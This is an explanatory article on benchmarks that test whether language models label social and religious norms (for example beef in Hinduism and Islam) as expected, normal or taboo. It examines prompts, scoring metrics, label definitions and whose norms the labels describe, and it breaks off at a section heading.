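# Using language models to label social norms as expected, normal or taboo: method, prompt sensitivity and reliability in religious-norm benchmarks

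## How norm-labelling tasks work

A social norm is a standard of behaviour shared by a group, such as queuing at a bus stop or speaking quietly at a funeral. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a good deal about these norms from the text they train on. To find out how much, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an answer key. In one small family of benchmarks, the model receives a short description of a behaviour and must label it expected, normal or taboo.

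A *norm item* is a short statement of a behaviour, with any context, such as a setting, a religion or a gender. A *norm label* classes the behaviour as expected, normal or taboo. Scoring compares the *model label*, which the language model gives, with the *reference label*, which the benchmark treats as correct.

### NormBank, ISN and BRAND

NormBank is the oldest of the three benchmarks and by far the largest. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a project of Stanford University and Meta AI, presents about 155,000 norms in English, collected from annotators living in the United States. The team intended the collection more as a source of knowledge for assistants and robots than as a test. Its norms depend heavily on context. Drinking coffee in a café is fine for a customer but out of place for a barista on shift, so each norm combines a setting and a behaviour with conditions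 such as the person's role or age, with an average of 2.63 conditions per norm. The paper uses the labels "expected", "okay" and "unexpected", while the released data files use "expected", "normal" and "taboo".

The Iranian Social Norms dataset (ISN) extended the format to Iran, with 1,699 norms in Farsi and their English translations. *Can I Introduce My Boyfriend to My Grandmother?* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2025) used it to test how well six language models classify Iranian norms. A first version appeared in 2024 as *PSN*, short for Persian Social Norms.

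BRAND, the Bilingual Religious Accountable Norm Dataset, applies the format to religion. Hossain, Mahmud and colleagues at BRAC University in Dhaka assembled its 2,417 norms, in English and Bengali, to look for religious bias in language models (*Is Lying Only Sinful in Islam?*, 2025). Hinduism supplies 27.4% of the items, Islam 26.9%, Christianity 24.4% and Buddhism 21.3%. A bachelor's thesis, *Beyond neutrality* (2025), also describes the project. BRAND is in effect an adaptation of ISN, with the same three labels and matching columns, including the environment where a norm applies, its "demographic features" (the area of life it concerns) and its scope. Hossain and colleagues cite ISN but don't describe their format as borrowed, and they write that they rebuilt the dataset "from the ground up".

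### One item from prompt to score

A prompt is the instruction given to a model. BRAND's English prompt for norm labels is a template with blanks for the religion and the norm. It instructs the model to consider the norm "in the context of the religion", defines each of the three labels in one line, and ends with an instruction to give "the correct category label in one word" without explanation.

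Hossain and colleagues use beef to illustrate how a label can depend on the religion, and their example can serve as a test item. If the prompt's blanks contain "Hinduism" and "eating beef", the reference label is taboo, so a model that returns "Taboo" scores one point. If the religion is Islam, the reference label is normal, and a model that returns either "Expected" or "Taboo" scores zero. Because scoring is all or nothing, the two errors count the same, although telling someone that Islam forbids beef is surely a worse mistake than telling them that Islam encourages it.

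The prompt is *zero-shot*, meaning it contains no labelled examples. A *few-shot* prompt would include some before the item to be labelled. The choice matters more here than in arithmetic because the border between "expected" and "normal" is a matter of convention. Labelled examples would show the model where the benchmark's makers draw that border. Without them, the model has only one line of definition and what it learned in training.

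Hossain and colleagues used the label prompt only for the BRAND items they had marked as specific to one religion, so labelling scores cover only those items. Adding up their published counts gives 454 items for Islam, 514 for Hinduism, 400 for Christianity and 272 for Buddhism. These total 1,640, or about 68% of the 2,417 items in BRAND. They used the other 777 to test whether a model recognises a norm as common to several religions. A further prompt reversed the main task. It gave the model a norm and its label and asked it to name the religion.

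Models do not always reply with "expected", "normal" or "taboo". Hossain and colleagues excluded blank and irrelevant responses, which changes the denominator used to calculate accuracy. If a model gets 100 items, gives usable answers to 90 and is right on 63, its accuracy is 70% (63/90) when the unusable answers are excluded and 63% when they count as wrong.

### Three jobs for a language model

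In a norm-labelling project, a language model can be the system under test, write the norm items, or assign the reference labels. The same project may well use models in more than one of these roles.

NormBank, ISN and BRAND were all written with help from language models. For NormBank, Ziems and colleagues had GPT-3, an OpenAI model, list typical roles and behaviours for each setting, with openings such as "some roles at a casino". Human annotators then described the circumstances in which each behaviour would earn each label. Ziems and colleagues trained three smaller models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on part of NormBank before testing them on labelling. They also tested GPT-3 in a companion task, where a model had to supply the circumstances that make a label true. For ISN, Anthropic's Claude drafted norms and provisional labels, and people assigned the reference labels. For BRAND, AI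 tools produced about 70% of the norms, and the rest came from religious books and scholarly sources. Hossain and colleagues used ChatGPT and DeepSeek for the writing, so they excluded both from the test.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models generate test material and judge the answers, mainly in machine translation. Each model ranked first on its own benchmark, even though its peers agreed on a different ranking. Writing the test and judging the answers each contributed to this bias, and doing both increased it. *Silencer* (2025) studies tests with an answer key, treating the model that supplies the questions and the model that supplies the labels as separate variables, and finds self-bias in mathematical reasoning and language understanding. Neither paper tested norm labels, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but the mechanism carries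 over easily enough because a model that wrote an item has already phrased the behaviour in the way most familiar to it.

Dropping the authoring models from the test removes the most direct source of this bias, but another may remain. Ziems and colleagues noticed that GPT-3's output, while often correct, tended towards the prototypical. If the same is true of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a set of norms that is 70% machine-written will lean towards textbook cases, which other models trained on similar text are likely to have learned too. Hossain and colleagues do not report separate scores for the machine-written norms and the ones from books, so BRAND's published results cannot show whether this bias is present.

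Confusing the labeller with the model being tested also leads readers to misinterpret results. If people who know the norms assigned the labels, a model's 90% agreement with them measures how closely it matches human norms. If a second model assigned the labels, the same figure measures how similar the two models are. If the tested model assigned them itself, the figure measures how consistently it repeats its own answers.

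### Temperature, and what a repeated answer is worth

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) rather than storing one answer to each question. The software then picks a token, using a setting called *temperature*. Suppose that for some item the model gives taboo a probability of 0.5, normal 0.3 and expected 0.2. At temperature 1 the software draws at random with those weights, so 100 runs would produce "Taboo" about 50 times. Lower temperatures make the most probable label more likely, because the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, taboo rises to about 0.66. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, "at least theoretically", as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts it.

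Hossain and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for all five models they tested, and the ISN tests did the same. Some variation remains even at this setting. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one model at temperature 0 gave 80 different completions because of the way servers process requests in batches. One-word labels should vary less than long answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that shorter answers expose fewer tokens to this kind of variation, and that the effect is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the variation at temperature 0 occurs only in the few items where a model is almost evenly split between two options. In norm labelling, those would presumably be the borderline items, which are the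 interesting ones.

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran its task three times because GPT-5 does not let users choose the temperature. The overall success rate stayed close to 96% in every run, even though the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the 43 requirements.

Temperature 0 also discards the model's uncertainty. An item to which the model assigns a 0.5 probability of being taboo and one to which it assigns 0.99 are both labelled "Taboo" every time. The setting can shift the score as well. *GYROval* reports a warning from Miller about this, with a true/false example in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 moved the expected value from 2/3 to 3/4.

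### Counting right and wrong answers

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's label matches the reference label. Because the three classes differ a lot in size, accuracy alone can hide how the model labelled each class, which a *confusion table* shows. Each row covers the items with one reference label, and each column counts the items the model gave one label. Here is an invented example for 100 items.

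| Reference label | Model: expected | Model: normal | Model: taboo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 54 | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| Normal | 18 | 5 | 2 | 25 |
| Taboo | 2 | 1 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 74 | 8 | 18 | 100 |

The matches lie on the diagonal and total 54 + 5 + 12 = 71, an accuracy of 71%. This is only 11 percentage points better than answering "expected" to everything, which would score 60%. *Accuracy per class* is calculated separately for each row. It is 54/60 = 90% for expected, 12/15 = 80% for taboo and only 5/25 = 20% for normal. The model mislabelled 20 "normal" items, 18 of them as "expected".

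Accuracy per class has a blind spot of its own. A model that answered "taboo" to every item would get 100% on taboo. To catch this, one reads down the column as well. *Precision* is the share of a given model label that is right, and *recall* is another name for accuracy per class. The F1 score combines them so that a low value on either side drags the result down:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

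In the invented table, the model labelled 8 items "normal" and was right on 5, so precision for that label is 5/8 = 0.625. Recall is 0.20, which makes F1 2 × 0.625 × 0.20 / 0.825, about 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.81 for "expected" and 0.73 for "taboo". The plain average of the three F1 scores is 0.61, ten points below the model's accuracy on the same items.

The benchmarks report different metrics, so comparing their results is risky. The best model on NormBank's labelling test, RoBERTa, reached an accuracy of 75.4% and an F1 of 72.1%. ISN reports F1 for each class. BRAND reports accuracy for each class and charts how the errors divide between the two wrong labels.

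### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or independent labelling gives the same labels, and *validity* is the degree to which those labels measure what they are meant to measure. People who work with temperature 0 can mistake reliability for validity, since an answer that never changes looks like a confident one. *GYROval* states that determinism makes output reproducible but does not guarantee that a test measures what it is meant to measure.

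A model might strongly associate beef with prohibition and ignore the religion in the prompt. If it were run 100 times on beef in Hinduism and 100 times on beef in Islam, it would answer "Taboo" all 200 times. Its reliability would be perfect, but every label for Islam would be wrong. The labels for Hinduism would be correct, but they would be poor evidence that the model knows anything about Hinduism, because it would give the same label for any religion. Researchers could detect this fault by changing the religion in the prompt, but not by repeating the same prompt.

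A model's labels for a single item can hardly be valid if they are unreliable. If the model labels the same norm expected, normal and taboo on different runs, at most one of those labels can be right, so low reliability limits validity.

Accuracy measures agreement with the reference labels, so it indicates validity only to the extent that those labels are valid. When a reference label is wrong about a religion's norm, a model that labels the norm correctly is marked wrong.

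## What "expected", "normal" and "taboo" mean

Each benchmark has defined "expected", "normal" and "taboo" differently, and some behaviours would change class from one definition to another. A match between a model's label and the reference label is therefore meaningful only if both labels use the same definition.

### From likelihood to permission

The table sets out the definitions in order of appearance. NormBank's paper calls the middle label "okay" and the last one "unexpected".

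| Wording | Expected | Normal | Taboo |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormBank, paper | required by duty or anticipated with high probability | permitted or anticipated with moderate probability | forbidden, stigmatised, taboo, or otherwise anticipated with very low probability |
| ISN, dataset | widely accepted and aligned with cultural norms in Iran | tolerated and permissible but not necessarily common or preferred | uncommon, atypical, and contrary to prevalent cultural norms in Iran |
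| ISN, test prompt | widely accepted | tolerated, permissible but not necessarily common or preferred | uncommon, atypical |
| BRAND, dataset | generally accepted and encouraged in a religious community | tolerable or permitted, but not prioritised | uncommon, discouraged, or outright forbidden |
| BRAND, label prompt | widely accepted and encouraged | tolerated or permissible, though not necessarily preferred | atypical or strongly discouraged |

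Ziems and colleagues wrote each NormBank definition in two parts, one about duty or permission and one about probability. Probability was closer to their purpose, since they chose the language of expectation to describe regularities in behaviour, call their norms descriptive, and warn users not to take advice from them. Prospective annotators had to pass a short test on the labels. The correct answers were that reading a book is not "expected" of an airline passenger, and that carrying a gun on an aircraft can be "expected", presumably of someone like an air marshal.

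The label names in the released data files fit some entries better than others. One entry labels breaking the speed limit as taboo for anyone who is not an officer. Another labels eating with one's hands in an arena as taboo for a person who is not alive. No custom forbids the dead to eat, so the annotator evidently meant that this would not happen, and "unexpected" would be a more accurate label than "taboo".

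Saffari and colleagues cite NormBank's online repository for their label scheme, which may be why ISN uses the label names from the data files. Their new definitions leave out duty, extend "normal" to whatever people tolerate, and require a "taboo" act to be both uncommon and contrary to Iranian norms. Their test prompt omits the second requirement, so a model that took "uncommon, atypical" literally would label any rare behaviour taboo, however innocent. The introduction to the *Persian Social Norm Dataset*, ISN's forerunner, has the same three definitions but describes the label as showing whether a norm is appropriate, inappropriate, encouraged or discouraged. These four terms express approval or disapproval, and they do not match the three labels one to one.

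Hossain and colleagues took the change further by describing BRAND's label as a moral judgment and adding "encouraged" to one end of the scheme and "discouraged" to the other. All three of NormBank's definitions and two of ISN's contain words about frequency, but in BRAND only the definition of "taboo" still does.

### What people do and what they approve of

A *descriptive norm* is what people in a group commonly do, and an *injunctive norm* is what they approve, require or forbid. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) credits this classification to Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri drew a similar distinction based on people's expectations, summarised in a paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). People follow a descriptive norm, such as a fashion, because they expect others to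 follow it. A social norm, such as queuing, also depends on people believing that others think they should follow it.

The grammar of a sentence often shows which kind of norm it expresses. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) contrasts "People never eat on the bus", which an observer could check by riding buses, with "You should not eat on the bus", which observation could not confirm. The grammar of a norm item can also reveal its label. Ziems and colleagues removed negations such as "never" and "refuse to" from their behaviours, along with loaded words such as "should" and "properly", which left bare acts such as "spit". BRAND, by contrast, includes items already phrased as commands, such as "Avoid charging extra money on top of the loaned amount", and a model could guess from the word "avoid" that this rule is not taboo without knowing anything about Islamic finance.

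Descriptive and injunctive norms usually coincide, because people mostly do what others want of them. *The Role of Network Structure and Initial Group Norm Distributions* (2019) gives recycling as an exception, since everybody should recycle but many people do not.

Exceptions like this expose a gap in NormBank's definitions. If an act can be required, permitted or forbidden, and its probability can be high, moderate or very low, there are nine combinations. The two halves of NormBank's definitions agree on only three: required and likely, permitted and moderately likely, and forbidden and very unlikely. In the other six, the act satisfies two definitions at once, and the definitions contain no rule for choosing between them.

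Three awkward cases show how the later wordings cope.

| Case | NormBank's paper | ISN's test prompt | BRAND's label prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling, where people agree on the duty and only half of them do it | expected (duty) or okay (probability) | expected | expected |
| Knitting on a bus, which is rare and bothers nobody | okay (permission) or unexpected (probability) | normal or taboo | normal or taboo |
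| Breaking the speed limit, where most drivers do it and people disapprove | unexpected (prohibition) or expected (probability) | normal, for want of anything closer | taboo |

The ambiguity over knitting comes from the prompts. ISN's full definition of "taboo" joins its conditions with "and", so a rare act that offends nobody is clearly "normal". BRAND's prompt uses "atypical *or* strongly discouraged", so being rare is enough to make an act "taboo". If the reference labels follow the fuller definition, a model that follows BRAND's prompt literally will lose points.

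Mixing up what people usually do with what they should do probably does little harm in a café or a dentist's office, where customers generally pay and patients generally sit still. It matters more in religion, where a rule can be central to a faith without being common practice. People often fall short of the fasting, almsgiving and honesty that scripture prescribes. Hossain and colleagues mix the two senses in BRAND's documentation, describing a norm as a rule that people usually follow in daily life and its label as a moral judgment.

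### The two senses of "normal"

"Normal" is the most misleading of the three words. In ordinary speech, calling an act normal suggests that people commonly do it. The benchmarks use the word for acts that people are allowed to do, whether or not those acts are common.

Ordinary usage is also mixed. In *Normality* (2016), Bear and Knobe asked 92 people recruited online about 20 everyday quantities. Some estimated the average amount, some gave the ideal amount and the rest gave the normal amount. These are five of the results.

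| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television watched per day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies told per week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Percentage of middle-school students bullied | 27.59 | 2.31 | 27.26 |
| Money cheated on taxes | 604.56 | 136.45 | 636.60 |

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal, compared with about a third expected by chance. The ideal's influence varied widely. The normal number of lies was 74% of the way from the average to the ideal, recalculated from the table as (24.25 − 8.43) / (24.25 − 2.75) = 15.82/21.50. For bullying, the same calculation gives 0.33/25.28, or about 1%. The normal amount of tax cheating was above the average, and so further from the ideal.

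In a further experiment, Bear and Knobe tested cause and effect using an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar". They showed people 100 pictures of stagnars, each graded for how well it worked, and varied both the typical length and the best length. When participants adjusted a picture to look like a normal stagnar, both lengths influenced the result. When other participants made an average one, the best length did not shift the result towards itself and, if anything, shifted it slightly away.

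So "normal", for these English speakers, meant something like "usual, and more or less as it should be". BRAND's middle class, "normal", doesn't mean either of these. Praying in a mosque is normal in everyday English because it is both common and approved, but the correct label is "expected". The correct label for a rare but permitted act is "normal", even though such an act sounds abnormal. In both cases the everyday meaning of "normal" suggests the wrong label, and a one-line definition has to override it. NormBank's original label, "okay", didn't have this problem.

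Models do worst on "normal" items, and the word itself may be part of the reason. The small difference between permitting an act and encouraging it may also contribute. Running the same prompt with "permitted" in place of "normal" would help to separate the two explanations. Language complicates this, because Bear and Knobe's questions were in English and about amounts, and the word in BRAND's Bengali prompt may have different associations. ISN's tests always used the English word, since Saffari and colleagues kept the instructions in English even when the norm was in Farsi.

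### Obligatory, optional, forbidden

Logicians have a three-way division that looks almost the same. Deontic logic is the study of reasoning about obligation and permission. Its traditional scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, starts from a single notion, "it is obligatory that p", and writes it OB p. With ¬ for "not", the others follow:

- p is permissible if ¬OB ¬p (there is no obligation to avoid it)
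- p is impermissible if OB ¬p (there is an obligation to avoid it)
- p is optional if ¬OB p and ¬OB ¬p (there is no obligation either way)

Everything is then obligatory, optional or impermissible, and only one of these if obligations do not conflict. These categories do not depend on how often people do something. People violate obligations, as the encyclopedia notes, so OB p ("it is obligatory that p") implies nothing about what they do.

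The labels "expected", "normal" and "taboo" correspond poorly to obligatory, optional and impermissible. In logic, whatever is obligatory is also permissible, so a model that labels a compulsory prayer "normal" because it is permissible has made no logical mistake. Only the phrase "not necessarily preferred" in BRAND's prompt steers the model away from that label.

The larger mismatch concerns acts that are good but not required. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who has borrowed a friend's car must return it on time, while buying the friend dinner as well goes beyond the call of duty. The dinner is optional but not a matter of indifference, and according to the encyclopedia, writers have regularly confused the two. BRAND's prompt would label the dinner "expected", since people encourage such acts. The acts that logicians call optional are therefore split between "expected" and "normal".

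In deontic logic, forbidding an act is equivalent to requiring people not to do it. The same rule can therefore appear in a benchmark as "charging interest", which is taboo, or as "avoiding interest", which is expected, so the proportions of "expected" and "taboo" items depend partly on how the benchmark's writers worded the rules.

### The five rulings of Islamic law

Islamic law has long had a finer scheme, in which an act is obligatory, recommended, permitted, disliked or forbidden. It is better to do recommended acts and avoid disliked ones, but failing to do so is not a sin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, this fivefold division entails the logicians' threefold one, which Islamic thought had therefore embraced by the eleventh century. The logicians' version merges recommended, permitted and disliked acts into one category, while BRAND's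 wording groups them differently.

| Ruling | Deontic logic | BRAND's label prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | obligatory | expected |
| Recommended | optional | expected |
| Permitted | optional | normal |
| Disliked | optional | normal or taboo |
| Forbidden | impermissible | taboo |

The prompt defines "expected" in terms of encouragement and doesn't mention duty, so the label covers both "obligatory" and "recommended" acts. The five daily prayers and an extra voluntary prayer at night would get the same label. A model that wrongly classed the voluntary prayer as compulsory would still label both correctly.

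"Disliked" acts have no settled place among the three labels. A common example is wasting water while washing before prayer. BRAND's dataset description puts "discouraged" acts under "taboo", which would include this one. The label prompt reserves "taboo" for what is atypical or *strongly* discouraged and defines "normal" as tolerated though not necessarily preferred, which fits the example better. If the reference label follows the description and the model follows the prompt, a reasonable answer counts as an error. BRAND has 53 taboo items specific to Islam, but none of its 13 columns records the ruling, so the labels alone are not enough to tell how many of those acts are forbidden and how many are only disliked. Schools of law also disagree about individual acts.

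The logicians' merger preserves whether a believer is free to choose, while BRAND's preserves whether the religion approves of the act. Someone who asks a chatbot what Islam requires of them needs to know whether they have a choice.

### Two classes, three or five

Saffari and colleagues defend three classes as a compromise. They argue that using only "expected" and "taboo" would oversimplify cultural nuances, while too many categories could create ambiguity.

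They are right about that pair, which has no class for an act like knitting on a bus. The more obvious two-class scheme, though, is "allowed" and "not allowed", which covers every act and loses only the difference between permission and encouragement. That difference is real, and ISN adds a middle class to capture it, but ISN's annotators agreed least on that class.

The objection to using more classes is weaker still, because ambiguity depends more on the borders between classes than on their number. A labeller can reach the five Islamic rulings by asking whether a believer may do something, whether a believer may leave it undone, and, if both are allowed, whether the religion prefers one to the other. None of these questions requires weighing "tolerated" against "widely accepted". Answering them may need specialist knowledge, but so would labelling with three classes.

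There are better practical reasons for keeping the number of labels small. Only 27 of BRAND's items are taboo norms specific to Buddhism. Splitting these evenly between "disliked" and "forbidden" would leave 13 or 14 in each class, so a single answer would change the accuracy for that class by about seven percentage points. The five rulings also belong to one religion, and a benchmark that compares four religions needs labels that suit all of them.

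Dataset makers could record the finest distinctions a tradition offers and merge classes when they compare religions, since merging is easy afterwards but splitting a class means labelling everything again. They could also record how common an act is in a separate column, so that frequency is not confused with approval.

### Whether the labels form a scale

The three labels can be treated as ordered, and NormBank's released files number them 0 for taboo, 1 for normal and 2 for expected. Mistaking "expected" for "taboo" is then an error of two steps, and mistaking it for "normal" an error of one. Accuracy ignores this order and counts both mistakes equally.

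Two models with the same accuracy can differ considerably in how far their errors are from the correct label. Hossain and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, labelled 83.6% of "expected" items correctly in Bengali, and that 78.3% of its errors on them were "taboo". For 100 such items, that works out to 16.4 errors, of which 12.8 are two steps out and 3.6 are one step out, for a total of 12.8 × 2 + 3.6 = 29.2 steps. A model with the same accuracy whose errors were all "normal" would be out by 16.4 steps.

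It is less clear that the labels form a scale. If they did, most mistakes should fall on the neighbouring label. ISN's annotators fit this pattern, since they disagreed mainly over "expected" and "normal", but BRAND's models do not. When they mislabelled an "expected" item in English, every model chose "taboo" more than 70% of the time. Negative phrasing may explain some of this, because a model given "Avoid charging extra money" might judge the charging and overlook the "avoid". Another possible explanation comes from deontic logic, which groups the obligatory and the impermissible together as "non-optional" because neither leaves a choice. On this reading, a model that labels an "expected" item "taboo" has recognised that the religion has a rule but mistaken a requirement for a prohibition.

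The same point affects one of BRAND's main conclusions. Hossain and colleagues find that wrong labels tend to be "expected" in English and "normal" in Bengali, and infer that models present religious norms as stricter in English and more lenient in Bengali. But whether an error exaggerates strictness depends on the reference label as well as the model's answer, because the labels run from disapproval to approval and a religion is strictest at both ends of that scale. Changing "taboo" to "expected" makes a religion look far more lenient. An error from "normal" to "expected" may make it look more demanding, although the prompt defines "expected" only in terms of encouragement.

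Researchers who accept the order still have to decide how far apart the labels are. If each step counts as one, "expected" and "taboo" remain equally bad answers for beef in Islam, where the correct label is "normal". Anyone who weights errors by distance should publish the weights with the full confusion table, so that readers can substitute their own.

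## Whose norm is being labelled

A norm label is incomplete without a *reference group*, the people or tradition whose norm it is meant to describe. "Eating meat is taboo" is neither true nor false until someone names that group. Adding "in Hinduism" helps but is still not specific enough, because Hinduism has about a billion followers, a vast body of scripture and no central authority to settle the question.

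### Four readings of one label

The sentence "In Hinduism, X is taboo" has at least four possible meanings:

- scripture or religious law forbids X
- religious authorities, such as priests or scholars, forbid X
- most Hindus avoid X
- Hindus disapprove of people who do X

What most Hindus avoid is a descriptive norm, which a survey of behaviour could establish. The other meanings are injunctive, but each needs different evidence: a text, a ruling, or people's reactions to someone who does X.

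*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes norms as standards that a community enforces through sanctions, which may be as quiet as silence or avoidance. It adds that norms vary a good deal between groups and over time. By this definition, a rule in a holy book that nobody enforces would not count as a norm of the community. But a believer who asks a chatbot what their religion forbids may well be asking what the book says.

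### Beef, alcohol and meat

Besides beef, Hossain and colleagues discuss alcohol and meat-eating. For all three, the label can change within one religion as well as between religions.

BRAND labels beef as taboo in Hinduism, and this label has strong support in India. The Pew Research Center (2021) surveyed nearly 30,000 Indian adults in 2019 and 2020. According to IDR (2021), an online magazine about development, 72% of the Hindus surveyed said that a person who eats beef cannot be Hindu. Fewer said the same of a person who does not believe in God. These answers measure disapproval rather than how many Hindus eat beef. Hindu texts may be less clear-cut, since Quartz mentions references in Hindu mythology to gods and ancient Hindus eating meat, though it does not specify beef.

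Beef is labelled normal in Islam, but how well that label fits depends on the country. Islamic law permits beef everywhere, and in Bangladesh, where most people are Muslim, serving it is unremarkable. In India, laws on cow slaughter have become politically contentious, and a Muslim there might reasonably call serving beef at a public event taboo.

The norm against alcohol in Islam is more stable. Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* found widespread agreement that drinking is immoral. Mic's *3 Simple Charts That Explain What Muslims Believe* puts the share who object at 62% in southern and eastern Europe and as high as 91% in Southeast Asia, so the share varies by region but remains a majority. Some Muslims still drink, privately or publicly. Authorities matter most for narrower questions. The Columbian reports that Muslims seek religious edicts on whether they may wear perfume containing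 alcohol or work in a restaurant that serves it. A benchmark item on perfume would therefore need to identify the authority whose ruling it reports.

In other religions, the label for alcohol depends on the sect or caste. Hossain and colleagues describe drinking as generally permissible in Christianity, but full members of the Salvation Army, a Protestant church, promise to abstain. Hossain and colleagues also note that Hindu traditions differ and that Brahmins, the priestly caste, may not drink.

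Meat-eating varies most. The table applies the definitions in BRAND's label prompt, which counts an act as taboo even if it is merely atypical. The regional figures are the share of Hindus in each region who told Pew they were vegetarian.

| Reference group | Evidence | Label for "eating meat" |
|---|---|---|
| Hindu texts | often praise vegetarianism | normal or taboo |
| Hindus in northern India | 71% vegetarian | taboo |
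| Hindus in southern India | 30% vegetarian | normal |
| Hindus in eastern India | 18% vegetarian | normal |
| Strictly vegetarian Buddhists | avoid meat | taboo |
| Other Buddhists | many eat meat | normal |

The figure for eastern India is most relevant to BRAND because that region includes West Bengal, where most people speak Bengali. A Hindu there who calls eating meat normal accurately describes local practice, whatever the texts recommend.

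Even "vegetarian" and "not vegetarian" are too crude for some of these norms. Pew Research Center found that 39% of Indian adults, across all religions, call themselves vegetarian, while 81% restrict meat in some way. Some avoid only certain meats. Others abstain on certain days, so whether a meal is normal or taboo for them would depend on the day.

### How an added fact can reverse a label

The conditions attached to each NormBank norm partly address this problem. Ziems and colleagues borrowed their framework from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to theatre, with settings as stages and people as actors playing roles. The framework also covers personal attributes, the environment (including the time of day and the country) and whatever else a person is doing.

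The resulting norms are *non-monotonic*, meaning that a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. In ordinary deduction, if A implies C, then A and B together also imply C, whatever B is. In a counterexample from Ziems and colleagues, it is typically okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working.

Their annotators recorded such conditions with AND and OR. Spitting at a dentist's office, for example, is "unexpected" under this rule:

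role is dentist OR (role is patient AND patient is checking in)

The rule does not cover a patient rinsing after treatment, so that case can have a different label. The label for dancing varies widely with context. Dancing is okay in many casual settings and expected of a professional dancer, but Ziems and colleagues class dancing in public with the opposite sex as forbidden in an Islamic cultural context.

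This detail describes the person acting and the situation, but doesn't always identify the group whose standards apply. About 24% of NormBank's norms mention an identity attribute such as country, religion, gender or age. The other 76% name neither a country nor a religion, and since every annotator lived in the United States, the standards that apply are American by default.

Naming the group does not guarantee that the labeller knows its norms. One annotator marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, and another marked it as unexpected. Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreement to familiarity with the festival. Both annotators were judging the same group, so at least one of them was wrong about its norms.

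### The context missing from BRAND's prompt

BRAND's columns also record some context, but religion is the only context included in the label prompt. The environment column is "Anywhere" for 1,359 of the 2,417 items (56%). The other 1,058 have a particular setting, most often a place of worship (445) or the home (306).

For those 1,058 items, the prompt includes the setting only if the wording of the norm reveals it. Wearing shoes, for example, is normal at school and taboo in many temples. Without the setting, the model may label a different situation from the one the reference label describes, and the error then looks like ignorance of the religion. The same applies to the age and gender columns, so a rule for women can appear in the prompt as a rule for everybody. Hossain and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,640 items used with the label prompt have a particular setting, so the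 effect on the scores is unknown.

"Anywhere" poses a different problem because it implies that the label holds in every setting. That may be true for honesty, but it is harder to defend for food, where the label can depend on fast days, illness and who is at the table.

BRAND has no column for sect, school of law or country. Hossain and colleagues mention the rule against Brahmins drinking, but BRAND has no obvious place for it. Their only example of an ethnicity is "Any", and their examples of social status concern wealth rather than caste.

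*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) classifies norms along six dimensions that could serve as a useful checklist for such a prompt. They include the culture, the situation, whether the wording prescribes behaviour or describes it, and whether people comply because of formal rules or informal pressure. BRAND's label prompt supplies the culture, in the form of a religion, and leaves the model to infer the rest. *Cultural Compass* uses country as a practical proxy for culture but allows for narrower groups.

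### "Canonical or mainstream"

Hossain and colleagues recognise that religious practice varies by sect, region and individual. They say they recorded "canonical or mainstream interpretations" to keep the labelling consistent and clear, and they acknowledge that the dataset therefore cannot reflect the full diversity of religious life.

The choice is reasonable for a dataset of this size. Labelling every norm for every sect would have multiplied the work, and many norms, such as fasting in Ramadan, hardly need separate labels for each sect. But a "canonical" interpretation follows authoritative texts, while a "mainstream" one follows most believers, and the two can differ, as they do over meat in eastern India. Hossain and colleagues don't explain which takes priority.

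What counts as "mainstream" also depends on the place. BRAND focuses on South Asia, and Bangladesh in particular, but the label prompt mentions neither. A model that answers for Christians worldwide could lose points for disagreeing with a label that reflects Christianity in Bangladesh. It would also lose points for correctly reporting a minority tradition.

A single standard that covers several traditions can produce misleading scores, as Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) found with *FaithfulBench*. The benchmark scores the advice that models give to religious users, from −1 for advice that runs against the user's tradition to +1 for advice that upholds it. The standard for most traditions is a single text or body of texts, such as the Catechism for Roman Catholics. For Protestants, the team first wrote 100 scenarios covering six families of denominations and gave the models one shared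 guide. Average scores ranged from +0.79 on Lutheran scenarios to +0.32 on Methodist ones. The team concluded that the scores reflected which denomination the guide resembled, and discarded the scenarios.

They then wrote 50 everyday pastoral questions and answered each one seven times, using the texts of seven Protestant traditions. The traditions gave the same practical advice on 78% of the questions, differed only in emphasis on 6%, and disagreed in substance on 16%, mainly over the use of force, oaths, rules about the body and the calendar, and money and household matters. The final Protestant test has 36 questions, all taken from the 78% that got the same advice.

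This approach makes the reference labels less likely to be wrong but leaves out the contested questions, so the scores probably overstate how well the models do. The percentages are also rough, because one family of models wrote and compared all the answers. Still, if Protestants alone disagree on about one question in six, a single label for "Christianity", which also includes Catholics and Orthodox Christians, is likely to be wrong for many believers on a fair number of items.

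### Two meanings of "specific"

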